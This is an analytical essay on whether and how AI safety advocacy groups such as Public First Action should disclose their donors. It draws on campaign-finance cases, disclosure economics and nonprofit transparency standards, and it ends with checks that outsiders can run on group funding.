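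People on the industry side can appeal to high stakes too. In Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, accused the publication's funders of "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Anyone who believes that could decide that Build American AI's donors are too important to lose.

### Who counts as weak

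One argument for disclosing less is that publishing donors' names puts the weaker side's donors at greater risk. Leamer got his list of targets easily because Transformer publishes its funders, and powerful opponents can do more with such a list. Donors to the side that the White House and the richest investors favor have little to fear from being named, while donors to the other side may have a lot to fear. On this view, the weaker side can fairly disclose less.

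Whether that works for Public First Action depends on whether the group or its cause is supposed to be weak. The group is strong, since it has raised more than $100 million and is run by two former congressmen. Its cause isn't very unpopular either. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Opposing a data center is different from wanting safety rules for AI models, but in many towns neighbors would object more to a donation to Leading the Future than to one to Public First Action.

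A group with very wealthy backers may well have some vulnerable donors too, such as an OpenAI engineer who gives $5,000. The group's money doesn't protect her. Someone who gives $5 million has a much weaker claim to privacy. The group can therefore ask for privacy for particular donors, but it can't claim for itself the protection owed to the vulnerable.

The one good objection is that a hostile government has more ways to hurt a rich donor than an ordinary donor. But Leading the Future's donors would face the same danger under an administration that disliked them, and they still gave under their own names.

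Some people in the effective altruism movement, which officials have been attacking, favor more openness. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called groups tied to the movement part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, sees the attention as a chance to open up rather than retreat, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson was talking about explaining the movement's ideas, not naming donors, but the same reasoning applies to donors because critics already know many of the connections, and secrecy makes the rest sound worse.

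### Lawful means and standard practice

Someone who wants higher taxes on the rich is not a hypocrite for paying only what she owes today, because she wants a rule that binds everyone and her own extra payment would barely change the budget. A group can likewise want Congress to make nonprofits name their election donors while disclosing only what the law requires now.

Only a group that wants such a law can use this defense. Public First Action's agenda is about AI, and Transformer noted that the group is not trying to clean up American politics. It could use the defense if it endorsed a donor disclosure bill that would also bind it. But donor disclosure isn't much like taxes. One person's extra tax payment makes little difference to the budget, while a group that names its donors gives the voters in its races most of the benefit right away, whatever other groups do.

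An AI company that publishes only what the law requires about its models could use the same defense, since it is also acting lawfully. A group that relies on this argument can still campaign for stricter laws, but it can't easily shame a company for obeying the current law.

Another defense is that the arrangement, as Michael Cohen put it, "seems pretty standard." If most people in politics know that 501(c)(4)s keep donors private, nobody is being tricked, and donors gave on that understanding. It would be unfair to change the terms afterward, or to single out one group for doing what hundreds do. Other AI nonprofits rely on the same rules. Innovation Council Action, for example, doesn't have to disclose even how much it has raised until it files an annual return, according to Transformer.

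The custom of keeping donors' names private makes it unfair to publish existing donors' names without asking them, but it is a weaker excuse for taking new gifts on the same terms. Cohen himself gave to the super PAC under his own name.

Public First Action also made an unusual gift of $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. The fund spent $1 million on ads for Manny Rutinel, a state legislator who had sponsored Colorado's AI law, and $1 million against Shannon Bird, his opponent in a Democratic primary for the U.S. House. The ads dealt with immigration, drug prices and voting rights. Rutinel won on June 30, 2026, and Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the gift the next day. Neither group had announced it, and the fund did not have to report it until July. The $2 million was in addition to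 the $24.3 million that went to Public First Action's own super PACs.

Shanna Ports, a Campaign Legal Center lawyer, told Transformer that sending money through another PAC with its own electoral history is relatively uncommon. She compared it to "pop up" PACs, which groups create just before an election to hide their donors until after the vote. Public First Action replied that it had not paid for any particular ad and that the fund chose what to run. The gift may also have had ordinary reasons: the district is 40 percent Latino, the fund had endorsed Rutinel months earlier, and such groups are often better at turning out voters. But Public First Action could have had those benefits and still announced the gift in June. When it backed Scott Wiener through another group's PAC earlier in the year, the public knew well before election day.

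### What voters are owed

Even if Leading the Future disclosed nothing, many people would say that Public First Action should still name its donors, because it owes disclosure to voters, not to its opponents. Voters have an interest in knowing who is paying to change their votes and what those donors want. Another group's silence doesn't reduce that interest and, if anything, increases it, since voters then have less information.

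A skeptic can answer that groups owe voters only information that would help them. David Primo judges disclosure by how much it adds to what voters already know, which is a reasonable test. A voter who knows that Public First Action wants stricter AI rules may learn little more from a list of people who want them too. Another old argument for anonymous speech, which the Supreme Court accepted in Margaret McIntyre's case, is that readers can judge an unsigned leaflet by what it says.

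That argument fits McIntyre's leaflets better than these ads, because readers can judge a message on its merits only if it contains the case its funder wants to make. Her leaflets gave her reasons for opposing a school tax, and readers could weigh them. Most of the AI networks' ads contain no argument about AI. A viewer in Colorado could check whether Bird had voted as the ad said, but couldn't tell from the ad that its funders cared about something else.

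So voters should be told an ad's purpose as much as its donors' names, and Leading the Future's disclosure falls short here too. Anyone could look up the donors behind the contradictory MAGA ads that Koltai found, but voters would have had to work out that the ads were meant to influence AI regulation. A safety group could do better than its opponent by mentioning AI in its ads, without naming any donor.

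### The hypocrisy charge

Transformer's main complaint in April was that a group demanding openness from AI companies was hiding the source of its own money. The publication added that the donors it could identify came from communities that value transparency and candor. Safety campaigners criticize the industry for similar secrecy. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) attacked Build American AI for paying influencers to promote its views without disclosing the payments. An industry lobbyist can easily answer by asking who funds Public First Action.

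The charge of hypocrisy is relevant to whether people should trust Public First Action, but not to whether AI companies should be more open. A dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous if all the group's undisclosed money came from one investor. But the group's case against AI companies is that insiders with a lot to gain shouldn't decide by themselves what the public may know, and it asks the public to accept its own decision about its donors. A lawmaker who notices this may give less weight to the rest of what the group says.

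Openness about AI models and openness about donors protect the public from different things. A company that publishes its test results and reports its incidents helps people avoid harm from a system they may never have used or agreed to. Donor disclosure helps voters judge a message and makes it harder for a politician to owe someone a favor in secret. Transformer conceded that these dangers differ greatly in size, but argued that both kinds of openness are meant to let outsiders check for themselves.

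Secrecy about donors works like secrecy about AI safety. An AI company that calls its model safe and an advocacy group that calls its donors sincere both ask outsiders to believe something that only insiders can verify. Few members of the public would read a safety report or an FEC filing, so they depend on specialists who do. Both a company and a group can also mislead people by publishing only flattering information.

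The argument that groups demanding transparency from AI companies must disclose their own donors fails in two ways. First, publishing a donor list exposes individual people, some of whom have jobs to lose and a constitutional right to associate in private, whereas publishing a model's test results exposes a company. Second, people who want AI companies audited don't usually want them to publish everything. An auditor can examine a model in private and then report what is wrong with it. Similarly, an outside accountant could check a donor list and tell the public whether, for instance, any one donor gave most of the money.

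A movement that demands audits can therefore decline to publish every donor's name without being inconsistent, as long as it lets someone outside check its donors. Public First Action has not announced any such check. The analogy alone can't justify demanding the names of Public First Action's large election donors. That demand has to rest on what voters are owed and on the fact that Leading the Future's donors are already public.

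### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Donors to many political causes have no financial interest in the outcome. AI safety is unusual because many of the people most worried about the technology build it for a living and own shares in the company they work for. In September, Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. An employee with $10 million in shares who gives $100,000 to a super PAC would get it all back if the resulting rules raised the company's value by 1 percent. The same is true of an investor with the same stake who gives the same amount in the hope of lighter rules.

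*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organizations meant to oversee it. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. According to Citation Needed, critics have suggested that Anthropic supports rules that would benefit it.

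The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that test AI systems, published an open letter saying that companies should use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the members were closely tied to the industry and to effective altruist charities. One example was Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run an AI program at the funder Longview Philanthropy. A former job is weak evidence of bias, and someone who has worked inside a company may be a better judge of it. Guidelight publishes Hedley's history, so readers can decide how much it matters, which they can't do for Public First Action's unnamed donors.

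Defenders of these donors reply that safety rules might cost an AI company money, in which case an employee who funds advocacy for those rules is acting against her own financial interest. That would be good evidence of sincerity, and it counts in favor of many of the named Anthropic donors if the rules would hurt their company. The public can't give an unnamed donor the same credit because it can't see which company she works for.

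If conflicts of interest are the main worry in this field, an advocacy group would have to disclose more than an opposing super PAC does, at least about its largest donors. FEC reports list a donor's employer but not their investments. Someone who left OpenAI or Anthropic last year with millions of dollars in shares can appear in them as "retired", with no mention of the shares.

### What people can infer from silence

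In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that under certain conditions disclosure laws are unnecessary, because people can work out what a silent party is hiding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may say nothing but may not lie. Customers know a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If the label is blank, they should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three".

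Donor lists can be treated the same way. Suppose each advocacy group has a score from 0 to 100 for how reassuring voters would find its list, where 0 means one investor who stands to profit and 100 means thousands of people with nothing to gain. Suppose also that the scores are spread evenly and no group can publish a false list.

At first people assume that a silent group's donor list is average, so they score it 50 out of 100. Every group above 50 then does better by publishing. That leaves only groups between 0 and 50 silent, so people lower their guess to 25, and the groups between 25 and 50 publish too. The guess falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and keeps halving until only the group with the worst possible list has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling. *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides (Jiang, 2025), uses the same sequence for a manager selling a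 company.

Unraveling needs strong assumptions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), which models a salesman trying to persuade a buyer, assumes that the salesman loses nothing by telling the truth and that the buyer can tell whenever he withholds something. In politics, a group that publishes a donor's name can lose the donor. A nonprofit's voluntary list is also hard to check, because nobody outside the group can see who is missing from it. We therefore don't have to conclude, as we would if unraveling held in politics, that Public First Action's donors are about as embarrassing as donors can be.

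Unraveling also stops if some groups would stay silent whatever their lists looked like. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold news that is seemingly harmless to release. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. A political group that promised its donors privacy years ago, or whose donors are frightened, is like the manager with no news.

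Suppose a quarter of all groups would stay silent whatever their donor lists showed. Their average score is 50, because their silence has nothing to do with their lists. Among the rest, groups that score below 33 do better by staying silent. They make up another quarter of all groups and have an average score of about 17, so the average for all silent groups is 33. A group with that score does equally well whether or not it publishes. No group has a reason to change, so the unraveling stops there. If *p* is the share of groups that would stay silent regardless, the stopping point is 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

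| Groups that stay silent whatever their donors look like | Score people should give a silent group | Share of silent groups that are hiding a bad list |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 80% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 64% | 44 | 20% |

The more groups keep their donors private for innocent reasons, the less outsiders can infer from any one group's silence. American law lets 501(c)(4)s keep their donors private, and most do, so a silent group probably deserves only slightly more suspicion than an average one. It is therefore unfair to treat Public First Action's policy as proof of bad donors. The policy still isn't neutral, because groups with something to hide can adopt it too, and outsiders can't tell them apart from groups whose donors are afraid of being named.

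A group may also keep its donors private because it can't predict how people will react. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the finance professors Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a politician who isn't sure whether voters want to see a high income on a tax return, which suggests success, or a low one, which excuses a small tax bill. If the politician dislikes risk, publishing nothing is safer. In their model, people publish middling information and withhold extreme information. Public First Action supports candidates in both parties. A donor list full of prominent Democrats would hurt its Republican super PAC, and a list full of Republicans would hurt its Democratic one, so it might prefer silence even if its donors were neither embarrassing nor afraid.

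Real audiences also draw weaker conclusions from silence than the theory predicts. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good information and withheld bad information, but many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Voters rarely get such feedback, because they seldom find out who the hidden donors were. Reporters and lawmakers sometimes find out, so most of the pressure on a silent group will come from them.

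Readers should also be suspicious of partial disclosure. In a variation on the sales game, Milgrom let the buyer take in only a few facts. The salesman then gives the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst of these. Brad Carson made a partial disclosure when he said that Public First Action's donors include staff of OpenAI and other technology companies. A careful reader should guess that the donors he didn't mention would sound less impressive.

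Secret money can also make open gifts less convincing. Schnakenberg and Turner's *Dark Money and Politician Learning* models donors who spend openly, even against their own electoral interests, to persuade politicians that a policy is good. Such spending is persuasive because the donor sacrifices something. If donors can secretly spend money to cancel the electoral effect, politicians have less reason to be persuaded, and donors have to spend more in public to convince them. Nobody has accused any AI donor of doing this, but the possibility makes every named gift slightly less informative, including gifts from people who have only given openly.

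Leading the Future gets no credit in these models for naming its super PAC's donors, because the law requires it to. Voluntary disclosure by a safety group would be informative, and it would also change what people could infer from other groups' silence. If Guardrails Alliance named its nonprofit's donors, Public First Action's refusal to do the same would look less like standard practice and more like a decision based on who its donors were, even if its real reason was to protect a few frightened engineers.

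## Choosing and running a disclosure policy

A 501(c)(4) may publish its donors' names if they agree, so its board can choose any policy from naming no donors to naming all of them. The five policies below are ordered from most private to most open. Newsrooms, think tanks and grantmakers already use versions of some of them, but those organizations don't pay for candidate ads, so an AI safety advocacy group would have to change some of the rules.

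### The legal minimum

Public First Action publishes only what the law requires, though Anthropic announced its own gifts to the group. The policy protects every donor equally, including those with nothing to fear from disclosure, and costs almost nothing to run.

A rule against naming donors makes accusations hard to answer. If a rival says that a foreign billionaire paid for a group's super PACs, the group can deny it but can't prove the denial without breaking the rule. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, was in a similar position after documents about its funding from Bahrain were leaked. The institute and Bahrain had agreed to keep most of the donations secret. The institute said it took no money that might compromise its independence. An article from the London School of Economics (LSE, 2017) asked why, in that case, it had hidden a sum that may have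 come to nearly half of its funding.

### Totals and conflicts of interest, without names

A group can tell the public a lot about its donors without naming any. It could publish the number of donors and the share of its funding that came from the largest donor, from the largest five, and from people who work for each AI company or own a large stake in it. An outside accountant could check the figures against bank records and donors' answers to a questionnaire about their jobs and investments.

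This protects nearly everyone, and it shows voters whether somebody with a commercial interest is paying. It would even cover shareholdings, which FEC reports leave out. It requires paying an accountant and asking rich donors awkward questions about what they own. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to set up, does a little of this. Its *Transparency and Governance* describes its funders by type and says that its main corporate funding is never earmarked, so that companies can't steer its work.

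The categories are the weak point, because a group that picks its own labels will tend to pick flattering ones. "Technology employees" could mean two hundred engineers or one founder who draws a salary. The largest donor's share is much harder to present flatteringly. Small categories can also reveal who a donor is. If the table shows that one person at Google DeepMind gave $2 million, colleagues may guess who it was, but moving that person into "other" hides the gift that readers most need to know about.

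### Naming the donors of election money

Transformer objected to Public First Action's secrecy about election money, not about its polling or events. A group could meet that objection by paying for all its election work from a separate account and publishing the name, date and amount of every gift to it. The names of donors who only wanted to fund policy papers would stay private. If Public First Action had done this, it would have named the donors of about $26 million, including the $2 million it gave to Latino Victory Fund. By its own fundraising totals, it could still have withheld the names of other donors who gave well over $30 million.

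The separate account is legally awkward if it exists to fund a particular super PAC, because a donor who pays into it comes close to making a contribution in the nonprofit's name, which the straw donor ban forbids. If the nonprofit instead uses the account to buy its own candidate ads, the gifts are plainly contributions and it has to report them anyway. The simplest version of this policy is therefore for the nonprofit to ask those donors to give directly to the super PAC.

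Some donors will refuse, which is the policy's main drawback. The policy can also fail without anyone noticing, because private money can pay for the office, salaries and polling that the election staff use. That money also raises the limit that tax law puts on the group's election work. To make the separation meaningful, the board has to split shared costs between the accounts. It also has to define election work broadly enough to cover payments to any political committee, including its own, and any ad that praises or attacks a candidate in an election year. Without the rule on ads, the policy would not cover the ad about Josh Gottheimer.

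### Naming donors above a threshold, with reviewed exceptions

Most voluntary standards take this form. The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) is a network of 500 newsrooms. Its *Membership Standards* says that members generally name anyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and limit anonymous donations to 15 percent of revenue. News outlets used to argue to INN that a "firewall" between donors and reporters was enough. INN rejects this argument because the public can't see whether the firewall works.

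Transparify, a project that rates think tanks and advocacy groups on how openly they report their funding, uses the same 15 percent threshold. A four-star organization lists every donor above $5,000 in at least four size brackets, and a five-star one also shows how much each donor gave and for which projects (Transparify, 2016). Transparify's *What do we rate?* explains that an organization can list donors as "anonymous", but if they provide over 15 percent of its money, it can't earn more than three stars, which counts as not transparent. Public First Action would fall under that limit, since its own totals show that roughly 60 percent of its money came from donors it hasn't named. Build American AI names no donors, so it would do no better.

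Two of these rules would work badly for a group involved in elections. INN advises newsrooms to put anonymous gifts into general support, so that no secret donor can pay for a particular story. But a 501(c)(4) can give general support money to a super PAC, so an advocacy group should instead restrict anonymous gifts to research or education. The 15 percent cap limits the total of anonymous gifts but not the size of each one. A group that raised $100 million could take $15 million from a single anonymous donor and still comply, so it also needs a limit on each anonymous gift, perhaps $50,000.

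Someone then has to decide who qualifies for an exception. IRE, an association of investigative journalists, names everyone it knows to have given $10,000 or more and allows anonymity only when its Finance Committee approves. That is better than letting a fundraiser decide, but a finance committee also has a reason to approve requests, because it has to balance the budget. An outside reviewer, such as a retired judge on a fixed fee, would have less reason to do so. The reviewer would see the donor's name and the evidence of danger, and the group would publish only the number of anonymous donors and their combined total, for example six donors and $140,000.

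The disclosure threshold lets small donors, such as an OpenAI engineer who gives $4,000, stay anonymous without explaining why. Larger donors stay anonymous only if they can show the reviewer that being named would put them at real risk. Some rich donors who just dislike publicity will stop giving, and the group also has to pay the reviewer.

Donors can get around a threshold by splitting a gift among relatives or sending it through a company or donor-advised fund. A group can prevent the second by naming the person behind the gift. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, for example, lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and marks it as a gift from a donor-advised fund. Exceptions also tend to grow when money is short. The same IRE document proposes ending a ban on gifts from sources the association can't identify, provided staff warn the board and the Finance Committee 15 days in advance.

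A partial list with no stated threshold is much less useful. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First Action, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, another 501(c)(4) that works on AI policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names three organizations and several individuals as supporters. It gives no amounts, and it introduces the names with "including", so readers can't tell who is missing. That is still more than Public First Action has disclosed.

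### Naming everyone promptly

The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that promotes openness in government contracts, comes close to full disclosure. Its *Our finances* lists each institutional funder with the amount, duration and grant agreement. That suits an organization funded by foundations, which expect to be named publicly.

If an advocacy group with thousands of supporters named every donor, it would publish the politics of people who gave $50. Transparify doesn't ask for this, because it assumes that such small donors can't influence an organization. Naming everyone protects the group, which has no hidden names left to leak, but harms the supporters who are most exposed. Once the group has promised a complete list, a clerical omission can also look like a lie. Transparify rates an organization "deceptive" if its list looks complete but conceals an important donor, though it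 has given that rating only once.

Prompt disclosure is valuable under any of these policies. Transparify takes away a star when funding information is more than two years old and gives no stars after three years. That schedule works for judging think tanks but is too slow to help voters. Latino Victory Fund's first ads for Manny Rutinel appeared on June 9, 2026, Transformer reported, and the vote was on June 30. If Public First Action had promised to announce every transfer to a political committee within two days, Colorado voters could have learned about its $2 million two or three weeks before they voted.

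### Policies that last

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published its grants for over a decade, so its record shows which parts of a disclosure policy last. It stopped writing in depth about most grants in 2016, as Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant* notes. It stopped naming most of the individuals it funds in 2023, and stopped writing short summaries of most grants in mid-2025. It still publishes a list of its grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the list includes the vast majority of grants, usually within a few months, and leaves some out in rare cases to protect a grantee's safety, privacy or effectiveness.

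The exception for effectiveness would be dangerous in a campaign group. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* gave the example of grantees working on contentious political issues, whose opponents could use the information to prepare. Every advocacy group could say that about every donor, so a reviewer who accepted it would soon be publishing nothing.

Publishing names takes much less work than publishing explanations. EA Funds, which makes grants to effective altruist projects, found its detailed payout reports time-consuming and launched a simple database listing each grant's recipient and amount with a summary. Inside Philanthropy points out that the Wyss Foundation just posts a text list and that Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey uses a Google spreadsheet.

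There is some evidence that openness doesn't ruin organizations that try it. *Promoting transparency among nonprofit organizations*, an account of Transparify's first years published by the Norwegian research institute CMI, covers 169 think tanks in 47 countries from 2013 to 2016. Dozens became more open about their funding, and only two became less so. CMI concludes that openness has no drawbacks for think tanks. That goes too far, because the think tanks with the most to lose could have declined to change, and any that regretted becoming more open might be embarrassed to reverse the decision.

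CMI also found highly open think tanks in Ethiopia and Pakistan, and no link between a country's political freedom and its think tanks' openness. One organization used its five-star award to defend itself against an attack by its own government. This evidence weakens the claim that a hostile government always makes secrecy necessary, though think tanks like these probably rely more on foundations than on local donors who could lose their jobs. In *What is think tank transparency?*, Transparify says it is undecided about whether groups in difficult political environments deserve a different standard.

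### When anonymity pays

A board can compare anonymity with disclosure by putting every effect into dollars over the same period. Anonymity pays only if

M + H > D + pC

M is the money the group would lose if it named its donors. H is the harm to donors that anonymity prevents. D is what the group loses by being known as secretive, such as the support of allies who avoid it. The chance that the names become public anyway is p, and C is the further loss if they do.

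Suppose a group plans a two-year, $20 million program. It expects to lose $5 million if it names its donors, none of whom is in danger, so M is $5 million and H is zero. It estimates that a reputation for secrecy would cost it $1 million (D) and that the chance of exposure is 0.3. With all amounts in millions, anonymity then pays only if 5 is greater than 1 + 0.3C, so the cost of exposure, C, has to be less than about $13.3 million, or two-thirds of the program's budget. If naming donors would lose the group only $1 million, that loss would be no larger than D, and anonymity would never pay.

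| Money lost by naming donors (M) | Anonymity pays if exposure would cost less than (p = 0.1) | (p = 0.3) | (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |
| $2 million | $10 million | $3.3 million | $1.3 million |
| $5 million | $40 million | $13.3 million | $5 million |

The answer depends mostly on M. If Abby Wood's finding that about 2 percent of donors quit applied here, the group would lose around $400,000, which is less than D, so anonymity could never be worthwhile. If a single donor would withdraw $5 million, anonymity is the better choice unless exposure would be ruinous. The board should therefore ask its few largest donors, and treat their replies with some caution, because a donor who prefers privacy loses nothing by threatening to leave.

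The last column matters because a secret donor can still be exposed after the program has ended. If the chance of exposure is 30 percent in every two-year period, it is about 83 percent over ten years. But most dark money never comes to light, so 30 percent may be far too high an estimate for two years.

Some harms to donors should be handled separately from the cost-benefit calculation. Suppose twenty of the donors work for companies that would resent the gift, each has a 1 in 200 chance of losing a job over it, and a lost job costs $300,000. H, the expected harm to donors, is then $30,000, too small to affect the result. But the twenty would bear that harm while the group got the benefits of openness, so it makes more sense to protect them first and apply the rule to everyone else. If they gave $1 million of the $5 million at risk, and one publicity-shy investor gave the other $4 million,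 a group with reviewed exceptions could keep the twenty by leaving them unnamed. Hiding the investor as well would pay only if the secret getting out would cost the group less than $10 million.

No one has measured any of these inputs well, and p is a guess because nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed. Past losses from exposure range from none visible at the Sierra Club to the closure of Coca-Cola's network. If a group's secrecy is already well known, D should include only the trust that a new policy would win back.

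The rule also doesn't account for what the group may owe voters. In the first example, if exposure would cost $5 million, anonymity leaves the group $2.5 million better off, an eighth of its budget. A board that believes it owes voters the donors' names can treat that $2.5 million as the cost of disclosing them.

### Donors who already have a promise

A group that changes its policy shouldn't publish the names of people who gave on a promise of privacy. It first has to find out what each past donor was told. Some will have a written pledge, some only a remark from a fundraiser, and some nothing. The group should then announce a date after which the new rules apply to every gift.

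Next, it can write to the earlier donors, starting with the largest, and ask for permission to name them. Arizona's 21-day opt-out is a useful model, but a group that has promised privacy should treat an unanswered letter as a refusal.

Suppose 40 earlier donors gave $30 million, and 25 of them, who gave $12 million of it, agree to be named. The group would publish those 25 names and say that 15 other people gave $18 million under promises made before the new policy. It would also commit to spending whatever remained of the $18 million on work other than elections. The remaining balance, shown in its accounts, should shrink every year.

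Money that has already gone to super PACs is harder to deal with, because nobody can take it back. Public First Action could still say how many people gave its $24.3 million and how much the largest donor gave. That would break no promise unless the group had also agreed to keep the totals secret. If three people had supplied most of the money, voters would learn that important fact without learning any names.

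The group should also correct any promise it can't keep, such as a fundraiser's assurance that nobody will ever know who gave. The Buckeye Institute ruling that Brunson describes still lets the IRS learn who a charity's largest donors are, and the agency can also ask a 501(c)(4) for donors' names.

### Gift agreements and refusals

Epoch AI's trouble over the FrontierMath benchmark began with a contract that required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name the company publicly. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says the contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so the contract explains only part of Epoch's silence.

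An advocacy group shouldn't sign anything that lets a donor veto what it discloses. The agreement should say what the group will publish and when. The donor should confirm that the money is their own and that they can legally give it, and should agree to report a new job or a large new stake in an AI company. INN recommends that newsrooms put their independence policy into donor agreements. An advocacy group's equivalent is a statement that donors have no say over its positions or the candidates it backs.

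The agreement should also allow the group to publish any limit on how it may use the money. Publishing the limit at the start would have prevented two months of confusion over Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action.

A group that refuses some gifts has less need for secrecy. The Midas Project, the AI watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed, takes no direct corporate contributions from the companies it monitors and no money from their leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes nothing from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. That second policy would have barred Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action, but not Dario Amodei's personal gift to Public First Action's super PAC. The Midas Project's policy would bar both, along with Greg Brockman's money to the opposing side, but it might allow a gift from an ordinary engineer with $10 million in shares.

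A general test can fill gaps in a group's donor rules. Embarcadero Media's *Donor Transparency Policy* lets the California news nonprofit's board reject any donor who presents a conflict of interest. An advocacy group could refuse any gift it would be unwilling to defend if the donor's name became public. It would turn away some lawful gifts, but a leak would then do it much less damage.

### Subpoenas, leaks and mistakes

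A group that keeps some donors' names private should plan for a demand to disclose them. Field reported that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received two subpoenas, one for the organization and one for Johnston personally. Staff should therefore keep donor information out of their personal accounts. The group should decide in advance how long to keep records, within the limits of tax and election law, and must not delete anything once a demand arrives.

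If a state official demands donors' names, the Supreme Court's decision in the New Jersey pregnancy center case lets the group challenge the demand directly in federal court. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises nonprofits to consider a protective order and to document how the demand could affect their supporters (*Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). A state's promise to keep the names confidential doesn't defeat the challenge, because government files can leak too. In October 2026 a court blocked the West Virginia attorney general's subpoena to environmental groups (Reason, *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits*, 2026). The group has fewer defenses against Congress or the IRS, and donors should know that before they give. The gift agreement can promise to warn donors of any demand, where the law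 allows, so that they can object themselves.

When donors' names leak, the first public answer matters most. The Sierra Club's true but misleading reply to its members did more harm than "we don't discuss donors" would have. A spokesperson who doesn't know the answer should say so and find out.

Even honest donor lists will contain errors. A group should post dated corrections where readers will see them and leave the old figure in place. Epoch first named OpenAI as a funder and only a month later explained that the company owned the problems. It then promised to disclose both sponsorship and data access from the outset. Its funding page now lists its work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but not the amounts. An election group has less time, because voters need the correction before the vote.

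### Checks an outsider can run

A reporter, donor or critic can check most of this without the group's help, and can run the same checks on Public First Action and Leading the Future.

- **Look up the super PAC and add up the entries.** Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, a page in its tracker of AI money, lists Public First Action under two slightly different names, with $4.87 million and $3.07 million. Together they supplied 94 percent of the $8.41 million that the committee had raised by September 30, 2026.
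- **Follow the money out as well as in.** The Public First super PAC had spent $4.43 million by the same date and reported no independent expenditures, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. A committee like that is passing money on, so look for it in other committees' reports.
- **Search for the nonprofit's name among the donors to unrelated committees.** That would have turned up the gift to Latino Victory Fund, though only after the committee's July report.
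- **Compare the group's list with its funders' lists.** Americans for Responsible Innovation gives no amount for Coefficient Giving. The funder's own record, Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, shows $3 million over two years.
- **Subtract the published gifts from total contributions.** The total is on the group's Form 990, which some nonprofits post themselves, as the AI safety charity FAR.AI does in *We are committed to transparency*. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, so posting it is not donor disclosure. What remains after the subtraction is small gifts and anonymous money, and if it is far above 15 percent the group should be able to explain why.
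- **Check the date of the newest entry.** A list that stops before the last election can't tell anyone who paid for it.
- **Ask the group how many donors it keeps anonymous, how much the largest gave, and whether any donor can stop it from answering.** It can reply to all of that without naming anyone.
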